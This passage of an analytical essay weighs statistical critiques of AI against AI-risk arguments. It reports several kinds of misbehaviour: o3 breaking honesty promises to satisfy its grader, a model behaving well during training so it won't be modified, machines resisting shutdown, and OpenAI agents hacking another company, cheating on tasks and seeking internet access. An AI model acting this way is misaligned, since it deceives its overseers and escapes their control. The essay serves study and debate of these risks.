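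*Against shallow anti-rational humanism*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, defends formal methods more sharply, though it does not mention Recht. It quotes a colleague who asks what critics of decision theory would use instead. In the comments, a co-author of a study of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, describes a method for working out when a homeowner should pay to remove it. The homeowner supplies one number, how much they would pay for a small cut in their risk of early death. Formal analysis can therefore be useful even when the goal is personal, though it is less useful to a town whose residents would each supply a different number.

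### The final mathematics exam

Recht's claim implies that machines will win wherever results can be scored unambiguously, so AI's victories on benchmarks do not count against it. Scoring is least ambiguous in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line.

In September 2026, Recht responded to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. He wrote in *Applied Pure Mathematics* (Recht, 2026) that he had learned nothing about fluids from it, but had learned that the step from school olympiad problems to million-dollar ones "was much shorter than I expected." He explains that mathematicians had spent decades building a series of increasingly hard tests to find talented people, and companies then trained computers to pass them. He calls the prize problems "humanity's final math exam" and says the remaining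 talents of a great mathematician cannot be benchmarked.

Two months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was also one of the prize problems, and the most famous of them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, described mathematicians racing to verify the proof. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

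The proof fits Recht's claim, but "training to a test" doesn't fully explain it. Tests normally have known answers, and the models had gone from problems people had solved to one that had been unsolved for 167 years. In 2019, by contrast, image classifiers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on photographs only slightly harder than the old ones.

Part of the difference is in the scoring. ImageNet counts every mistake, whereas a mathematician with a proof checker can throw away a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that works. This supports Recht's emphasis on measurement. But the Riemann hypothesis had a clear standard of success long before any machine could meet it. On Recht's account, engineers can infer from a clean measure that a task can be automated, but not when, so he could hold the right theory and still be surprised by the date.

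Recht's distinction between proving and understanding is also hard to test. Nobody can read a 17-million-line proof for insight, but a 76,000-line version appeared five days later. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both. Shorter proofs are often easier to understand, so length is a rough measure of part of what Recht considers unmeasurable.

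### Work that somebody has to judge

Paid work is a harder test of Recht's view, because much of it has no answer key. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects. Human judges compare each result with what a professional delivered, and the score is the share of results they consider at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

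Whether this counts against Recht depends on whether the judges' ratings are a measurement. They are by the standard of his paper on Meehl, because each project is either accepted or not and the score is an average. Developers also treat ratings as measurements when they train a model to predict people's preferences and use its predictions as a reward. On this reading, the index belongs with the benchmarks on which Recht expects machines to win.

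But this reading weakens Recht's case that machine learning has limits. If a judge's opinion is enough, a task can be measurable even when nobody can say what makes the work good, and only matters on which judges disagree remain beyond the reach of machines. Recht has already noticed part of this, pointing out that language models can now process patient records that Meehl's formulas could not have used, so that "machine-readable" covers more every day.

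Agents have gone from almost nothing to two fifths of the projects in a little over a year. If ratings do not count as a clean measurement, Recht would have expected this work to be hard for them.

How often the judges agree would help decide between these readings. Agreement meant little at first, because two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time by rejecting nearly everything. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, random judges would agree only 52% of the time. If real judges now agree much more often than that, they are applying a shared standard, even if none of them could write it down.

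Recht's claim risks becoming impossible to refute, because any reported success for a machine needs some measure of success. We can avoid this problem by asking whether the measure existed before anyone built the machine. Suppose an AI and an experienced head teacher each drew up a plan for a troubled school, and the developers had never trained the AI on ratings of such plans. The school would try each plan for a year without telling parents and staff who wrote it, then ask them which year they preferred. If parents and staff at many schools consistently preferred the AI's plans, Recht would be wrong that people must spell out what they want before a machine can provide it. The Remote Labor Index is only a partial test, since developers can train on human ratings of similar work.

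No such experiment would address his point about disputed goals, because some parents would still have wanted smaller classes and others a better football pitch. The vote would show only which group was larger.

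## How do AI-risk researchers answer the statistical view?

Jordan and Recht both treat the fear of superintelligence as a cultural problem. In Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview with the French newspaper *Libération*, Jordan called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks it is very harmful now that it dominates public debate. By the time of the interview, a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger to humanity, and AI agents at OpenAI had hacked another company.

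Jordan's most specific criticism was of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and now warns that AI could take control. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that we have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. In this account, we could then make as many copies as we liked, and pooling what they learned would lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan said, "None of the steps in this argument is credible."

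Two of the steps are more credible than that. Copying a trained model only means copying a file. Pooling also works already. In the y = wx example, three machines could each work out the slope for one row and then average their results, and developers train large models on thousands of machines in much the same way. None of this requires understanding the brain, and Hinton has suggested that these systems may learn by a better method than the brain's. Jordan is right to doubt the last step, because sharing work among machines makes training faster but is not evidence that abilities will grow exponentially.

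Recht compares today's warnings to the population panic of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in that decade, and *The Limits to Growth* then backed similar fears with a computer simulation. In *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026), he writes that charts and simulations give such predictions an "illusory objectivity". His current example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves itself and escapes human control. In *The Reverent in the Right* (Recht, 2026), he calls it "Bostrom fan fiction", referring to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* in 2014. After AI's successes in mathematics, Recht wrote that people should revise their assumptions about mathematics rather than publish "insanely long posts" about how Eliezer Yudkowsky was right. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

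### From description to dismissal

Neither man sets out his reasoning as a formal argument. A strong version of the general case against AGI and catastrophe would be:

1. A machine-learning system is a formula whose parameters an optimizer has fitted to data or rewards.
2. Such a system works well only where there is a stable pattern, plenty of data and a clear measure of success.
3. AGI would have to work well almost everywhere, and AI could cause a catastrophe only if it had that breadth or pursued goals of its own.
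4. Therefore AGI and an AI catastrophe are both unlikely.

AI-risk researchers can accept that machine learning is statistics and optimization. To conclude from this that there will be no AGI or catastrophe, a sceptic also has to claim that optimization cannot produce broad abilities or dangerous goals. A description of how engineers train a system doesn't establish either claim.

Stuart Russell, Evan Hubinger, Scott Alexander, Jacob Steinhardt, and Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside have all given reasons to doubt this step. They were answering the general argument rather than replying to Jordan or Recht by name.

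### A better optimizer can do more harm

Stuart Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the danger from AI is itself a problem of optimization. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, which will almost certainly leave out something people care about. A good optimizer will sacrifice whatever the objective omits if doing so improves its score even slightly.

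Suppose a hospital divides ten nurses between an emergency ward, where it measures results, and a ward for elderly patients, where it doesn't. The benefit to each ward is the square root of its number of nurses, so each extra nurse helps less than the one before. A program that maximizes the measured benefit will move all ten nurses to the emergency ward.

| Emergency nurses | Nurses for the elderly | Measured benefit | Total benefit |
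|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A weak optimizer that stopped at seven nurses would do little harm, while one that found the maximum would leave the elderly patients with nobody. Neither result depends on whether we call the program intelligent.

Recht would accept this example, since his own team found that a simulated humanoid could collect most of its points by standing still. Whether people can correct the mistake is a harder question. A hospital manager can switch the program off, but Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine would try to prevent this, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to accept correction. The nurses example doesn't show that a machine would resist being switched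 off, however. To do so, it would need to understand its own situation and have some means of acting on it, so this part of Russell's argument depends on how capable AI becomes.

### What the search finds

Russell's argument is about machines that pursue the objective their engineers gave them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider machines that pursue a different one. Training is a search through formulas, and some formulas carry out searches themselves, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. If training finds such a formula, engineers use one objective to score the model, and the model uses another to choose its actions. Good performance in training shows only that the two objectives agreed on the training cases. They may still differ on other cases, just as many different curves passed through the same three points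 in the worked example.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two models that gave the right answers for the wrong reasons. One was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. Another was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital took them. Neither case shows a model planning towards a goal. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) were more worried about a model that knows it is in training, behaves well so that nobody will modify it, and later pursues something else. At the time, this was a theoretical possibility without an example.

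Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applies the distinction between training and its product to language models in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing algebra are not thinking about either. Many neuroscientists believe that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. Alexander concludes that predicting the next word describes how a model learned but not how it works out an answer.

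His best evidence is an Anthropic team's study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model must track how many characters it has used. It represents the count as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions and makes comparisons by rotating such curves, which nobody could have worked out from the training objective. A separate internal feature for every possible count would be wasteful, and a single number would be too imprecise.

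The example is a good answer to the slogan that AI is "just a next-word predictor", but Jordan and Recht don't rely on that slogan. Recht had already written that nobody knows what a supposedly superintelligent optimizer is doing. Alexander's comparison with the brain is less convincing, because two systems that learn in similar ways may have very different abilities.

### An experiment on pleasing the grader

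Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models try to satisfy their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This is difficult to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what the developers want.

The team therefore set the grader's preference against that of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming job in which it could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish. The team used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable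 model might have recognised such instructions as a test.

They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

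Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so the margin of error is roughly seven points for the early difference and five for the late one. Sampling error cannot explain the growth. The team used arbitrary choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, to check whether the later version was simply better at learning from documents of any kind. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Behaviour changed much less when the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader.

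The results come from one training run of one model, without the usual safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. They also don't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. But ordinary optimization made the model's honesty depend on what it had learned about its grader, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues feared.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research model mathematically how such traits spread. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader will check. These answers earn 0.7 points on average and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.54. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + 0.5 × (reward − 0.54), the share of guessing answers rises to 21.6%. The general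 rule for an update of this kind is

change in share = step size × covariance(trait, reward)

where the covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more. The trait then spreads even if nobody intended to reward it.

Suppose the developers can run 100 updates. If they use a single training environment, all 100 reinforce any trick that works only there. If they spread the updates evenly over ten environments, only ten reinforce each local trick, but all 100 still reinforce guessing what the grader will reward, because that works in every environment. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Their framework is statistics applied to optimization, so Jordan and Recht could accept all of it and still have a reason to worry about what training produces.

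### Why present systems are a poor guide

Steinhardt joined Berkeley's statistics department, where Jordan also taught. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), he warns engineers against assuming that future systems will behave like larger versions of present ones. A small piece of uranium does very little, but enough of it packed closely together starts a chain reaction. Language models likewise became able to learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions once developers made them large enough. Steinhardt therefore thinks thought experiments about future AI deserve some weight, although engineers tend to distrust them.

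Some sudden jumps in AI performance come from how tasks are scored. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in 2023 that many apparently abrupt gains looked gradual on a finer measure. Someone who needs the whole task done will still see a jump.

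The sceptics' own record supports Steinhardt. Jordan's 2018 forecast about abstract reasoning has not held up well, and Recht has admitted that AI's progress in mathematics surprised him. In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht also concedes that none of the critics on his AI reading list would have expected coding agents to work so well, though he adds that OpenAI's staff didn't expect it in 2016 either. But progress could also surprise people by stalling, so Steinhardt's argument supports uncertainty more than alarm.

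Hendrycks and Woodside, who work on AI safety, point to the history of computer vision. In the 1980s, researchers treated it as applied mathematics, using geometry, control theory and optimization. Many talented people worked on it this way for years without solving it. Deep learning overtook their approach in the 2010s, mainly through experiments on benchmarks, and theorists still struggle to explain why many of its methods work. If theory could not predict which methods would succeed, it is unlikely to predict their limits.

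Jordan and Recht agree with much of this. Jordan says that AI researchers are "winging it", and Recht became known for experiments that exposed weaknesses in more sophisticated methods. But Jordan concludes that AI needs a proper engineering discipline, while Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that safety researchers should prepare for surprises and test their ideas on real systems.

### From capability to catastrophe

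A machine could match people at most intellectual work and still harm nobody, so the case for catastrophe needs further steps. Some people who take the risk seriously agree that these steps are poorly supported. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel supports work on the problem but thinks the classic arguments received too little scrutiny for the amount invested in them. The physicist Michael Nielsen believes the risk is real, but in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) he judges the arguments on both sides to be weak. On the other side of the debate, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument to answer.

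Nielsen later described a route to catastrophe that doesn't require a machine with its own goals. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI for help with an extremely dangerous virus, and the AI doing as it is told. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s, shows that some groups would ask for such help. Nielsen thinks many people find "rogue" AI implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole risk. He thinks the best counterargument is that societies usually deal with dangerous technologies as problems appear, for instance by controlling laboratory equipment. He expects this to work in the short term but doubts that it will keep working as AI speeds up discovery.

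The statistical view does little to rule out Nielsen's scenario. Protein structure prediction is one of the clearest successes Recht credits to machine learning, which may suit other problems in biology just as well. A sceptic would have to argue that AI will never be capable enough to help such a group, or that other safeguards will stop the group.

Sceptics also object to putting a number on the danger. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, complains that people are making up a probability of doom, and quotes Hubinger, now at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports an argument from Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematical research for AI safety straight after winning a Fields Medal. Tsimerman wants mathematicians to help because reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1%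 would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% is a guess. If the true reduction were one in a million, the expected number of lives saved would be about 8,000.

Nielsen dislikes the "probability of doom" because a single number encourages fatalism when the outcome depends on what people do. Recht makes a similar point when he calls AI doom scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". He means that they describe what the companies want to build, and that the companies have trillions of dollars to build it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects credit for a correct prediction, but it weakens the case that AGI is unlikely, because well-funded engineers often succeed in building what they design.

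Jordan attributes much of the alarm to self-interest. He told Cerf that AI companies want an excuse for missing financial targets once they are publicly traded, and that employees who resign in protest already have their stock options. He said researchers don't share the fear, and described the worried employees as naive people in their twenties, many of them from the humanities. That description doesn't fit Tsimerman or Hinton, or Russell and Steinhardt, who both worked at Jordan's own university. Nielsen points out that many worried researchers have given up fortunes, and that sceptics can also profit from AI. A financial motive is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

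Recht's complaint about priorities is harder to dismiss. In *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (Recht, 2025), he condemns the "general blindness of AI safety developers to what harm might mean". He thinks they worried about a machine that kills everyone to make more paperclips while neglecting harm that was already happening. Attention is limited, so he could be right even if the larger danger is real. But some research may help with both kinds of harm. A chatbot that learns to win high ratings by agreeing with a distressed user has a badly chosen objective, like the hospital's program.

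### Who should inspect the models?

Jordan blames the summer's incident on bad engineering. He says OpenAI let its agents do anything and encouraged the behaviour, whereas chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) emphasize that the agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Both accounts could be right. Poor containment would explain how the agents got out, but investigators would still need to find out why they tried. Engineers do sometimes cause explosions deliberately, in chambers strong enough to hold them, so Jordan's comparison is a reason to test dangerous behaviour behind better barriers.

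Both sides therefore have reason to want careful testing and outside inspection. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the incident. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the investigation showed that things were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied, so the company's early account would have been a poor basis for judging either explanation.

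Recht wants the inspection to be public. He urged Anthropic's newly rich employees to quit and help build "*truly* open AI models" that anyone could audit. Nielsen accepts that openness can spread power more fairly in the short term, but thinks it would eventually give dangerous abilities to too many people. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

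Private access for outside inspectors avoids that danger, but the public then has to trust what the inspectors and the company choose to publish.
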